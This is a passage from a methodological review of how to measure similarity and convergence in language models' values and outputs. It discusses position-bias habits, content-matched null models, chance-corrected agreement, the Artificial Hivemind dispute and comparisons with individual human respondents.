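A single scale does predict most choices. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to seven models in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case. Averages for individual models ranged from 93.4% to 95.6%, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did about as well as the far larger DeepSeek V3.2. Fit varied so little that noise could hardly create a capability trend among these models. The task may have inflated accuracy, because the outcomes in three of the domains were numbers of lives saved, which makes many choices easy. Average accuracy was lowest for policies,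 at 92.1%.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) directly tested the assumption of a single ordering. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 jokes, 50 potential victims of a runaway car, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. They presented every pair in both orders and under four prompts.

If each item has one score and all the items are equally noisy, the choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that a model that prefers i to j and j to k at least half the time must prefer i to k at least as often as the more frequent of those two preferences. Chawla and colleagues measured the average shortfall from this rule and compared it with simulated choices from a single-ordering null model. The real shortfall was larger in nearly all cases, even when they held the prompt and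 the order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

This test does not rule out every single-scale model. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, and unequal variances alone can break the rule. For example, if three outcomes have means 2, 1 and 0 and variances 0.5, 0.5 and 8, the first beats the second 84% of the time but beats the third only 75% of the time. However, a Thurstonian model cannot produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, so such examples are stronger evidence.

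Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture, which assumes that each answer comes from one of up to five orderings. In most cases it predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. For the dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Several orderings do not necessarily mean several sets of values. On the population task, for example, DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about a fact.

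These results are compatible with 94% accuracy because held-out accuracy depends only on which option a model picks more often, and a single ordering can predict most pairs correctly and still be systematically wrong about the rest. In the controlled tests, the shortfall was between almost zero and about nine percentage points larger than the null model's.

Averaging can create or hide agreement between models, which is a problem for claims of convergence. If one model always follows a certain ordering, and another follows it 60% of the time and its exact reverse 40% of the time, their expected shares of wins still correlate perfectly. In the real data, Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar average rankings of the victims, but some of their component orderings disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had dissimilar average rankings, but some of their components agreed. The average rankings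 of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B, both from Google, correlated at only 0.06.

The format of the question can also change the profile. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a customer's preferences. They asked how much the customer would pay for each of several flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and also what price change would make the customer indifferent between two offers. If a model's answers reflected a single dollar scale, the two formats would agree on average, but they disagreed for all six models. The best single scale differed from the average answers by 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments and by 19–45% for hotels. In 2–12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the answers in the two formats clearly favoured opposite offers.

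These judgements were about a customer, and the models' own values may behave differently. But the result shows that repeating one format averages out random variation without reducing the mismatch with the other format, so a profile can have reliability close to 1 even if another format would contradict it.

### How shared habits raise similarity

Repeating the same question doesn't distinguish an answering habit from a preference, because both recur. Two respondents with no preferences might each pick the first option 80% of the time. If both see every pair of outcomes once, with the same randomly chosen order within each pair, the outcomes that happen to come first more often will win more often for both. The outcomes' shares of wins will then correlate between the respondents at about (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36. If each respondent answers every pair ten times in that order, the correlation rises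 to about 0.85, because repetition averages out the randomness and leaves the habit. Showing each pair equally often in both orders brings the expected correlation to zero.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) is the best-known demonstration that such habits distort comparisons with people. The study put 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. All the models substantially favoured the letter "A", and the smaller ones often chose little else.

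To remove this bias, they averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options. Base models, which have only been pre-trained, then gave nearly equal probability to every answer, whatever their size or the question. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions, varied more between questions, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to those of the US population. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

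A respondent that always splits its answers evenly seems to resemble any group that is evenly divided. It is 5 percentage points away from a group that splits 55–45 and 40 points away from one that splits 90–10, regardless of what either group believes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the more evenly a subgroup's answers were spread, the closer the models appeared to be to it. The pattern also held on opinion surveys covering 60 American subgroups and 60 national populations. It offers an explanation for an earlier finding that base models best represent lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans, since those groups had the most evenly spread answers within their categories.

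Near-uniform answers can make two models look similar on one measure and unrelated on another. If both models split every answer almost evenly among the options, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is close to zero, so they look nearly identical. The correlation between their answers will be near zero too, because it is calculated from small random deviations from an even split.

### Habits in current models

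Chat models have moved away from uniform answers. *SimBench* (2025) tested how well models predict the spread of human answers to a question. Base models did better on questions that divide people, as the 2023 results would suggest, while instruction-tuned models did better on questions where people agree.

The order of the options still affects answers, but more for some models than for others. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose the better of two summaries, then swapped the summaries and asked again. GPT-OSS-120B chose the same position both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly prefers the second position and that DeepSeek-V4-Flash has almost no preference. A habit inflates similarity only if models share it. In the example above, if one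 respondent favoured the first option and the other favoured the second, the correlation would be −0.36 instead of 0.36.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean strongly towards answering "yes" and others towards "no".

More language models share the habit of avoiding the ends of a rating scale. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), people gave the most extreme answers 27% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.4 mini, and every language model tested used a narrower part of the scale than people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) calls this the most common failure of models that stand in for survey respondents. The narrowing inflates uncentred cosine similarities. The forced sort that Zheng and colleagues used prevents the narrowing.

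Mazeika and colleagues averaged answers over both orders of the options, so a preference for "A" cannot by itself explain their result. They argue that a model that picks "A" in both orders is expressing indifference. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took the money when the sum was raised to $10,000 and the car when it was lowered to $1,000. Averaging removes the bias toward "A" but cannot recover an underlying preference, so a weak model that answers mostly by habit will have a flat profile, in which any remaining noise has a larger effect.

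### A respondent with habits but no values

These findings suggest a stricter null model than shuffled labels, one that reproduces a model's answering habits but generates answers independently of the questions' content. We first estimate how often the model picks each position, answers "yes" or uses each point on the scale. We then generate random answers at those rates, keeping the same question wording and order that the real model was given. We compute a profile from these answers as we would from real ones, do the same for a second model, and record how similar the two profiles are. Repeating this many times gives the null distribution.

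Suppose two models compare 500 outcomes in pairs, ten times per pair, with both always seeing each pair in the same order, and their profiles correlate at 0.85. If both models pick the first option 80% of the time, this correlation is no evidence of shared values, because models answering only from that habit would correlate at about 0.85 on average. A test that shuffles the outcome labels would still make the agreement look overwhelming, since the shuffled correlations would exceed 0.07 only 5% of the time.

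Answering habits are hard to estimate because they can vary with the question. GPT-4o picks "A" regardless of the order of the options when it is close to indifferent, but not when it has a clear preference, so an average over all questions understates the habit on close calls and overstates it elsewhere. A common workaround is to give the model an input with no content and record which answers it favours. Many questionnaires allow another check because they include statements worded in opposite directions, which a respondent that ignored content would rate alike. *Probable but Not Valid* found that people's average ratings of the two kinds of statement differed by 2.00 points, while those of one model, Microsoft-Decision-1, differed by only 0.21.

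## Agreement that comes from the questions

Suppose a list of 500 outcomes contains 250 benefits, such as a cure for a disease, and 250 disasters. Of the 124,750 pairs, 62,500 pair a benefit with a disaster, and any sensible respondent will choose the benefit. Two respondents who each decide the remaining pairs by coin toss will still agree on about 75% of all pairs.

Correlations between utilities rise for the same reason. Fully shuffling the outcome labels removes all agreement, including this obvious kind, so the utilities of almost any two competent respondents will correlate more strongly than shuffled ones.

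Obvious questions can also make similarity rise with capability. Suppose that models' profiles share only the gap between benefits and disasters. If the gap accounts for 30% of the variation in weak models' profiles and 80% in capable models' profiles, similarity will rise from about 0.3 to 0.8 with no change in how the models rank outcomes within each group. Some of the rise that *Utility Engineering* reports could come from larger models having a better grasp of which outcomes are good. Testing this requires a content-matched null, which keeps the obvious agreement and randomizes the rest.

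### Three stricter nulls

In the invented example below, two models, C and D, rate three disasters and three benefits. The table also gives the average rating in a reference population, and the last two columns show each model's ratings minus that average.

| Outcome | C | D | Average person | C minus average | D minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills a million people | −3 | −2 | −2.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
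| An earthquake destroys a city | −2 | −3 | −2.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| An oil spill ruins a coastline | −1 | −1 | −1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A national park opens | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Malaria deaths fall by half | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors find a cure for cancer | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

C and D correlate at 26/28, or 0.93. Only 9 of the 720 possible orderings of D's ratings give a correlation with C at least that high, so a full shuffle gives p = 0.0125.

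We can make the test stricter by shuffling only within bands of similar desirability. D's disaster ratings then move only among the disasters, and its benefit ratings only among the benefits. This leaves 6 × 6 = 36 arrangements, whose correlations with C average 0.86. The nine arrangements that reach 0.93 are still among them, because none of the nine moves a rating between bands, so p is now 9/36, or 0.25.

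Shuffling within topics discounts agreement that comes from topic, but not agreement that comes from desirability. The pandemic and the cure for cancer both concern health, so a shuffle within that topic could swap them and destroy the obvious agreement that the cure is better. To discount both topic and desirability, a researcher has to shuffle within each combination of the two, which makes the groups small and weakens the test. With two groups of three outcomes, even identical profiles get a p-value of 1/36, or 0.028.

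Another approach is to calculate how much agreement to expect from the answers people give to each question. Suppose everyone in the reference population prefers every benefit to every disaster. Within each band, 70% of people share C's preference between neighbouring outcomes, and 90% share it between the best and the worst. If a share p of people choose one option, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 1 for the nine pairs that cross the bands, 0.58 for the four neighbouring pairs and 0.82 for the other two, which makes 12.96 expected agreements in 15 pairs. C and D agree on 13. The corrected agreement is

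(observed − expected) / (maximum − expected) = (13 − 12.96) / (15 − 12.96) = 0.02.

If we had assumed that unrelated respondents toss coins, the expected number would have been 7.5 and the corrected agreement 0.73.

We can also subtract the normative profile, the average profile of the population, and correlate what is left to get the distinctive similarity. For C and D, this is the correlation between the last two columns, −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero with only six outcomes.

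Under the shuffle within bands, C and D were still a little more alike than average, at 0.93 against 0.86. This method accounts only for the divide between benefits and disasters, while the other two also account for how most people rank the outcomes within each band.

### Agreement on exams

Exams pose a similar problem, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of the questions, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For two models with 50% accuracy, the minimum is 25%. On a yes/no exam, where two wrong answers must also match, the expected agreement is 82% for the first pair and 50% for the second. Raw agreement would therefore rise with accuracy even if the models had nothing in common except their correct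 answers.

Goel and colleagues correct for this with a score called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). For questions with k options, the expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The second term assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any wrong option. CAPA then divides the excess over expected agreement by the largest possible excess, as in the example above. After this correction, Goel and colleagues still found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

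However, the correction uses each model's average accuracy and ignores differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose every model answers the same 80% of a yes/no exam correctly and tosses a coin on the rest. Each has 90% accuracy, and any two agree on 90% of the questions. The formula's expected agreement is 82%, so CAPA is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, even though the models' errors are pure luck. Some of the similarity that CAPA measures may therefore reflect which questions are hard.

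Wrong options also differ in how tempting they are. If three wrong options are chosen equally often, two wrong answers match a third of the time. If one option attracts 80% of the wrong answers, they match 66% of the time. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate the probability of a match from the data. For each pair among 38 models, they calculate how often the other 36 models' wrong answers to each question match, then average over the questions. If both models in the pair err independently 10% of the time, we would expect both to be wrong on 5.3% of the questions that at least one gets wrong. They would give the same wrong answer on 1.8% of those questions if a third of wrong answers match, and on 3.5% if 66% do.

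A baseline taken from other models is useful for testing whether two models share more errors than most pairs do. It is less useful for testing whether models in general have converged, because a question that misleads all of them also raises the baseline.

Value questions usually have no answer key, so we can't correct agreement for accuracy. We can instead use how often people give each answer, as long as we calculate the expected agreement separately for each question.

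### Normative and distinctive similarity

Psychologists ran into this problem when they compared people's descriptions of themselves with descriptions by friends and relatives. In the 1950s, Lee Cronbach argued that such comparisons mix several kinds of agreement, including agreement that comes from a shared stereotype of what people are like. According to Allik, Borkenau and colleagues (2015), in *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, researchers responded by abandoning the topic for several decades instead of adopting Cronbach's fairly simple corrections. Michael Furr and others later separated a profile's normativeness (how closely it follows the group's average profile) from its distinctiveness (how far the person stands above or below average on each trait).

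Allik and colleagues measured the effect of this separation. They had 4,115 people in Czech, Estonian, Flemish and German samples rate themselves on 30 traits, and had someone who knew each person well rate the same traits. Each person's two profiles correlated at 0.57 on average. The researchers then standardized every trait by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. They used separate groups for men and women and, in two of the samples, for younger and older people. The average correlation fell to 0.41.

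Most of the agreement remained after the correction, as we would expect if friends know something about the particular person. The correction raised agreement in 15% to 22% of the pairs, depending on the sample, so a researcher can't simply subtract 0.16 from a raw correlation.

The problem is worse when a list mixes good and bad items. *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads* (Carlier, Karch and colleagues, 2024) uses ratings of emotions such as happiness, anger and sadness. Most people report more of the pleasant emotions than the unpleasant ones, so correlating romantic partners' raw ratings gave high similarity for all couples at all times. This made it hard to tell well-matched couples from poorly matched ones. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted averages from each emotion's ratings before comparing the partners.

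A researcher can also keep the profiles intact and change who is compared with whom. Etzel, Lüdtke and colleagues (2018), in *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families*, did this with the job interests of 1,624 German tenth-graders and their parents. They matched children with other children's parents at random, repeated this 1,000 times, and used the resulting correlations as the null distribution. Random pairing preserves whatever most mothers or most daughters have in common, so this is also a content-matched null.

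| Pair | Real families | Random pairs | Range of 99% of random results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother and father | 0.18 | −0.18 | −0.22 to −0.14 |
| Mother and daughter | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Father and daughter | −0.07 | −0.21 | −0.25 to −0.16 |

A baseline of zero would have made mothers and daughters look more alike than they are, because women tend to share certain interests. It would also have made fathers and daughters look unrelated, although they are clearly more alike than a random man and girl. Etzel and colleagues then made the test stricter by re-pairing only among families whose parents were about equally similar to each other. In this stricter test, the father–daughter correlation (−0.08, against −0.13 for random pairs) was within the range of chance.

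Re-pairing could show whether two models from the same company are more alike than two from different companies, but it can't show that all models are alike, because the random pairs would also be pairs of models.

### Whose average to subtract

The models' own average is the wrong one to subtract when testing for convergence. Suppose we subtract the average of m models from each of their profiles. The resulting profiles must add up to zero. If we rescale them so that the squares in each add up to 1, and they had equal spread to begin with, the square of their sum is

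m + m(m − 1)r̄ = 0,

where r̄ is the average correlation between pairs. So r̄ is always −1/(m − 1), whatever the models value. For ten models it is −0.11, whether they are unrelated or identical apart from noise. For two models it is −1. If we subtract the average of C and D from their ratings, each has exactly the opposite of what the other has left. (With unequal spreads the average correlation can differ somewhat from −1/(m − 1).) Subtracting the models' own average can still reveal which pairs are unusually close, but the average similarity no longer carries information about convergence.

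The average must therefore come from another population, usually people who answered the same questions. The desirability bands should also come from a source other than the models, since bands based on the models' own ratings would discount whatever the models had converged on.

An average over a few people contains sampling error, and subtracting it from every model's profile adds the same error to each one. If models vary around the true average as much as people do, subtracting an average over n people makes unrelated models correlate at 1/(n + 1). That is 0.17 for five people but only 0.02 for the 47 in the study by Huang and colleagues. The correlation is larger if models vary less than people do.

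Differences in how models use the scale can cause larger errors. Suppose two models spread their ratings half as widely as people do. Subtracting the full human average then leaves minus half of that average in both profiles. If this leftover varies as much as each model's own departures from the average, the two models will correlate at 0.5 even when those departures are unrelated. This is a realistic risk because language models tend to avoid the ends of rating scales. One remedy is to subtract the multiple of the human average that best fits each model's profile.

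Subtracting the normative profile also lowers reliability. If a profile has a reliability of 0.95, noise makes up 5% of its variation. If the normative profile accounts for 86%, subtracting it leaves 14%, made up of 9 points of real variation and 5 of noise. The distinctive profile then has a reliability of 9/14, or 0.64, and two models with exactly the same distinctive preferences would correlate at only 0.64. A low distinctive similarity is therefore weak evidence of difference unless the researcher has also measured reliability after the subtraction.

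### The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind

The clearest demonstration of these issues in language models concerns open-ended text, such as metaphors and product descriptions, rather than values. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. They collected 50 answers per model to each request and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average cosine similarity between two different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with only 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to different requests.

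*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) challenged this comparison because any writer who stays on topic will beat that baseline, much as any competent respondent beats a full shuffle. A current version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues describes the figure as a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline".

For a stricter null, Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. They took the answers of 43 models from the original study and, for 50 requests, separated the ideas by grouping the answers' embeddings into clusters. For 15 requests, they instead had Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, name the main idea of each answer from the text alone.

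| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas according to Claude | 0.70 | 20% |

Most of the difference between 0.11 and the scores that Jiang and colleagues reported therefore arises because the answers respond to the same request. Answers that express different ideas often have a cosine above 0.8, even though such a score looks extraordinary against the weaker null.

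Some excess similarity remained. In one of their tests, Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, which is 1.9 times the share for different clusters and 3.1 times the share for different ideas. But that test paired answers from the same model, so the ratios largely reflect how much each model repeats itself. For similarity between models, comparing the averages of 0.71 to 0.82 with the stricter medians of 0.70 and 0.72 is more informative. By that rough comparison, different models' answers are between 0 and 0.12 more alike than answers with different ideas.

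The stricter null could set the baseline too high or too low. All of its answers come from models, so any style that models share raises the baseline and hides some of their similarity. But it excludes every pair with the same idea, and independent writers would sometimes have the same idea, so the baseline may be too low. Answers from people would help with both problems. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three requests, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

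Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each request, and found that these came from about eight models on average. If each model wrote in its own way, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that if all 25 models wrote alike, 50 answers drawn at random would include any given model with probability 0.875, which makes about 21.9 models. Eight is between these extremes, but neither shows how many to expect from 25 models writing independently, and without that null the count is not evidence for or against a hivemind.

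The stricter null does not show that models are diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues classified the original answers to a request for a metaphor involving time and found that 90% compared time to a river. However, people have made that comparison since antiquity, and no one has measured how often they would make it if given the same request.

### Whether obvious agreement should count

All of these methods discard agreement on obvious matters, but there is a good argument for keeping it. Preferring a cure for cancer to an earthquake is a value, and a model won't necessarily have it. If badly designed training produced a model that preferred the earthquake, that would be the most important thing to know about it. A population's normative profile largely records what its members think is good. Removing it makes sense in personality research, which aims to tell people apart, but research on models'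 values often aims to check whether those values are acceptable.

This argument is sound if the question is whether models share basic human values. A researcher can then report how closely each model matches the normative profile. In the example, C correlates with the average person at 0.99 and D at 0.94. The product of these figures is 0.93, the same as the correlation between C and D, so their resemblance to people is enough to explain their resemblance to each other. The same could be true of the near-perfect correlations that Huang and colleagues found on everyday dilemmas, where models also match the human average closely.

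A claim of convergence usually means more than agreement that comes from the questions. Its practical importance depends on distinctive similarity, the similarity that remains after subtracting the average human answers. If the concern is that competing models share a fault, the relevant agreement is mostly on answers that people would not give. But subtracting the human average would hide a fault that most people also have, such as a common prejudice. It is therefore best to report both normative and distinctive similarity.

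### Choosing the questions

Researchers can also produce disagreement by their choice of questions. Suppose twelve models answer yes or no to a large set of dilemmas, and we keep only the dilemmas that split them six against six. Each model agrees with five of the other eleven, or 45%, on every remaining question. The average correlation is about −0.09, which is −1/(m − 1) again. The selection fixes this result in advance, even if the models agreed on 99% of the original set.

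In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) deliberately selected for disagreement to find gaps and contradictions in model specs, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. They had language models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following the user's instructions and giving sound business advice. Many of the requests had versions that pushed towards one of the values. Twelve models answered, and Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for scoring the answers to each request, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it).

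More than 220,000 requests produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 did so across most of the models. Zhang and colleagues then removed near-duplicates, favoring requests with more disagreement, and kept 43,960 where the models' scores had a standard deviation of at least 1.5 points. This is a sensible way to find flaws in a spec. But the retained requests can't show how similar models are in general, because they were selected for disagreement. The full set can't either, because every request in it forces a trade-off.

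On the Alignment Forum, a researcher who signs as Tim used the 43,960 requests to rank more than 3,000 values for each model and found that Claude's and Grok's rankings were negatively correlated. The rankings do capture something about the models, since Grok 4's predicted which value would win in 88% of held-out cases. But the requests were chosen because models disagree about them, so a negative correlation is unsurprising and doesn't show that Claude and Grok have opposite values in ordinary use.

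A single example can mislead in the same way. Jiang and colleagues used the metaphors about time to illustrate their hivemind. Schaeffer and colleagues tested that topic and eleven others on newer models. Of the twelve, its answers were the least varied within each model and the third least varied across all models.

Researchers studying convergence should therefore choose their questions before looking at any model's answers, for example by sampling them from real use. They should also report similarity separately for questions that people agree on and questions that divide them. If two models agree on 90% of questions that split people 95 to 5, they agree about as often as two people picked at random. On questions that split people evenly, two random people would agree only half the time, so 90% agreement between models would be remarkable.

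## Comparison with individual people

Average human answers are enough to discount obvious agreement, but they can't show whether models resemble one another more than people do. Two populations can have the same average profile even if everyone in one agrees and members of the other differ in ways that cancel out. Testing whether models are more alike than people therefore requires individual profiles.

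### Building a reference from individuals

People and models need to answer the same questions, because value profiles change with the questions. In *STONIC* (2026), which measured ten basic values in language models, benevolence and achievement ranked highest on one set of scenarios and security ranked highest on two others. The method of asking also affected the rankings, with universalism second under one method and ninth under another.

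The model and the people should also have the same task, scoring rule and number of answers, since a longer test gives a less noisy profile. Averaging a model's answers over several wordings similarly makes its profile less noisy than that of a person who answered each question once.

The models should also be compared with groups of people of the same size. Suppose ten models have an average pairwise correlation of 0.7, while pairs of people average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. About one human pair in six reaches 0.7, but the models' 0.7 is an average over 45 pairs, and such averages vary less than single pairs. A fair test would be to draw ten people at random, average their 45 correlations, and repeat this thousands of times. The standard deviation of those averages would be between 0.03 and 0.09, depending on how much of the variation comes from people who are unlike everyone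 else. The models would then be at least two standard deviations above the typical group of ten people.

Repeatedly drawing groups from a sample reuses the same people. A sample of 47 people contains about five billion different groups of ten, but these groups overlap heavily and share any peculiarity of the sample.

If one side of a comparison is an average, the other side should be too. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the highest correlation between one simulated participant and one person was 0.633. Averaging the participants on each side raised the correlation to 0.746. Pairs of people correlated at between 0.363 and 0.654, so the best individual match is within the human range, but the averaged figure would appear to exceed it.

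*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) has a better-matched design. The researchers collected completions of 846 word analogies from people and models. For each analogy, they randomly split the human answers in half 1,000 times and compared the average meanings of the two halves. Every model's average was further from the human average than the two halves' averages were from each other.

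Some comparisons omit the most important human figure, the correlation between individual people. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.72 between models and 0.47 between models and people. The models are therefore closer to one another than to people, but this doesn't show that they are more alike than people are, because people might also correlate with one another at 0.72.

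A matched test can still measure something other than what it was meant to. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) gave people and models the same creativity tests and found that the models' responses were much more similar to one another than people's were. But the models' responses also shared far more words, which by itself raises the similarity between text embeddings.

### Ten models and 47 Americans

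Huang and colleagues report the starkest contrast between models and individuals. They tested ten models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick from American companies, and Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM 4.5 from Chinese ones. The 3,000 dilemmas, from Reddit, are split equally among work, money, education, relationships and ethics. In one, a separated father plans to take his three-year-old son to a play day at his new partner's house, and the mother objects that he hasn't consulted her. The options include insisting on being consulted in future, proposing a meeting to revisit their agreement, and focusing on how much the boy will enjoy the day. Two experts asked to identify the option expressing a given value were right 91.3% of the time.

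The researchers recruited 55 people who were born and lived in the United States, and kept the 47 who passed at least three of five attention checks. Each person filled in the values questionnaire and then answered 120 multiple-choice items, which a pilot suggested would take about two hours in all. This left about 107 answers per person after excluding the attention checks, repeated items and a few permitted skips. Nine of the models answered all 15,000 questions in five wordings, and Grok 4 answered a tenth of them.

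The correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between models come from the dilemmas and show no divide between American and Chinese models. The human range of −0.79 to 0.98 covers both the questionnaire and the dilemmas.

### Unequal test lengths

The contrast is partly due to test length. If a respondent chooses a value 10% of the time, the standard error of that share is √(0.1 × 0.9 / n), where n is the number of answers. The error is 0.029 for a person with 107 answers and 0.002 for a model with 15,000.

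The size of this effect depends on how much the true shares vary across the ten values. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.05. The reliability of a person's profile is then 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.029²), or 0.75, so the profiles of two people with identical values would correlate at only about 0.75, while those of two identical models would correlate at almost exactly 1. The table gives the same calculation for other standard deviations.

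| Standard deviation of true shares | Two identical people, 107 answers each | Two identical models, 15,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.08 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

No pair of people could reliably reach the models' level on a test this short. Huang and colleagues planned for 107 questions so that the 95% margin of error would be at most 15 percentage points. That margin applies to how often a person picks a value when it is among the four options. As a share of all choices, the margin is about 6 points, while a typical value's share is 10%. This is precise enough for a rough estimate of one value, but a correlation depends on the differences among all ten.

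People were also inconsistent. When the same dilemma came up twice with its options in a different order, they made the same choice 69.4% of the time. We would expect this rate if they had a firm answer to 59% of the questions and picked at random on the rest. Random picks pull every share towards 10%, which flattens the profile and makes its variation harder to distinguish from noise.

The questions also differed. Each person's questionnaire was drawn at random from the full set of questions, so if each was drawn separately, two people shared fewer than one question on average. The models all answered the same questions, except Grok 4, which answered a smaller sample.

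Finally, a range is a poor summary for this purpose because it widens with the number of pairs, and 47 people form 1,081 pairs. If all 47 had answered at random, we would expect three or four pairs to correlate below −0.79.

Noise probably doesn't explain the whole contrast. If all 47 people had the same values and their true shares had a standard deviation of 0.05, at most a few pairs would fall below zero on the dilemmas, and none would come near −0.79. A figure that low requires people who either really differ or have almost no consistent profile. The −0.79 may also come from the questionnaire, where the calculation for 107 answers does not apply.

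On the dilemmas, the average profile of the 47 people correlates at 0.99 with the models' average, so it looks almost like the profile of another model. On the questionnaire, the correlation is 0.91. Averaging cancels both random errors and real differences between people, so the match would occur whether people differed a great deal around a common profile or hardly at all. The match does show that the models' shared ordering of values is not unique to models.

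### A reanalysis that would settle the matter

Because Huang and colleagues published their raw results, anyone can shorten the models' test to the length of the human one. For each model, we would draw a separate random set of 107 questions and calculate a new profile from the model's answers to a single wording. We would then average the 45 correlations between the ten models, and repeat all of this thousands of times. The human reference would be the average correlation between people in random sets of ten, calculated from the dilemmas alone.

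If the models averaged 0.9 on the shortened test and the sets of people averaged 0.4, most of the original gap would be real. If both averaged about 0.6, the original gap would mostly reflect test length. The gap will probably shrink considerably but not disappear.

Giving people and models tests of equal length would not quite make the comparison fair, because Huang and colleagues found that models' shares are further from 10% than people's. In the table, a spread of 0.08 gives a correlation of 0.88 at 107 answers, while a spread of 0.03 gives 0.52, so models could still look more alike than people even if everyone ordered the values the same way. To allow for this, a researcher should also split each respondent's answers in half and estimate reliability separately for people and models.

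Comparing individual choices would be even more informative, because two models that choose benevolence equally often get the same score for it even if they choose it in different dilemmas. We could count how often two models choose the same option on the questions each person answered, and how often a model chooses the same option as the person. People repeat their own choices only 69.4% of the time when asked again, so a model that matched a person on 65% of questions would be nearly as close to that person's choices as the person's own second answers. Comparing people with one another this way would require a new sample in which everyone answers the same few hundred questions.

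### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, compares 21 models with a much larger sample of people. The survey covered 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The comparison uses two dimensions of values from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and participation in decisions.

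The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Each person saw 20 of them and chose their favourite of four short responses to each. Two responses expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, the balanced one 0.5, and the traditional or survival one 0. A person's score on each dimension is their average over the relevant requests.

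Zhang and colleagues report that people's scores varied widely in every country, while the models' scores in English were almost all above 0.5 on both dimensions. They conclude that the models' responses align with only 41% of human preferences. To get this figure, they took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both.

### What the 41% measures

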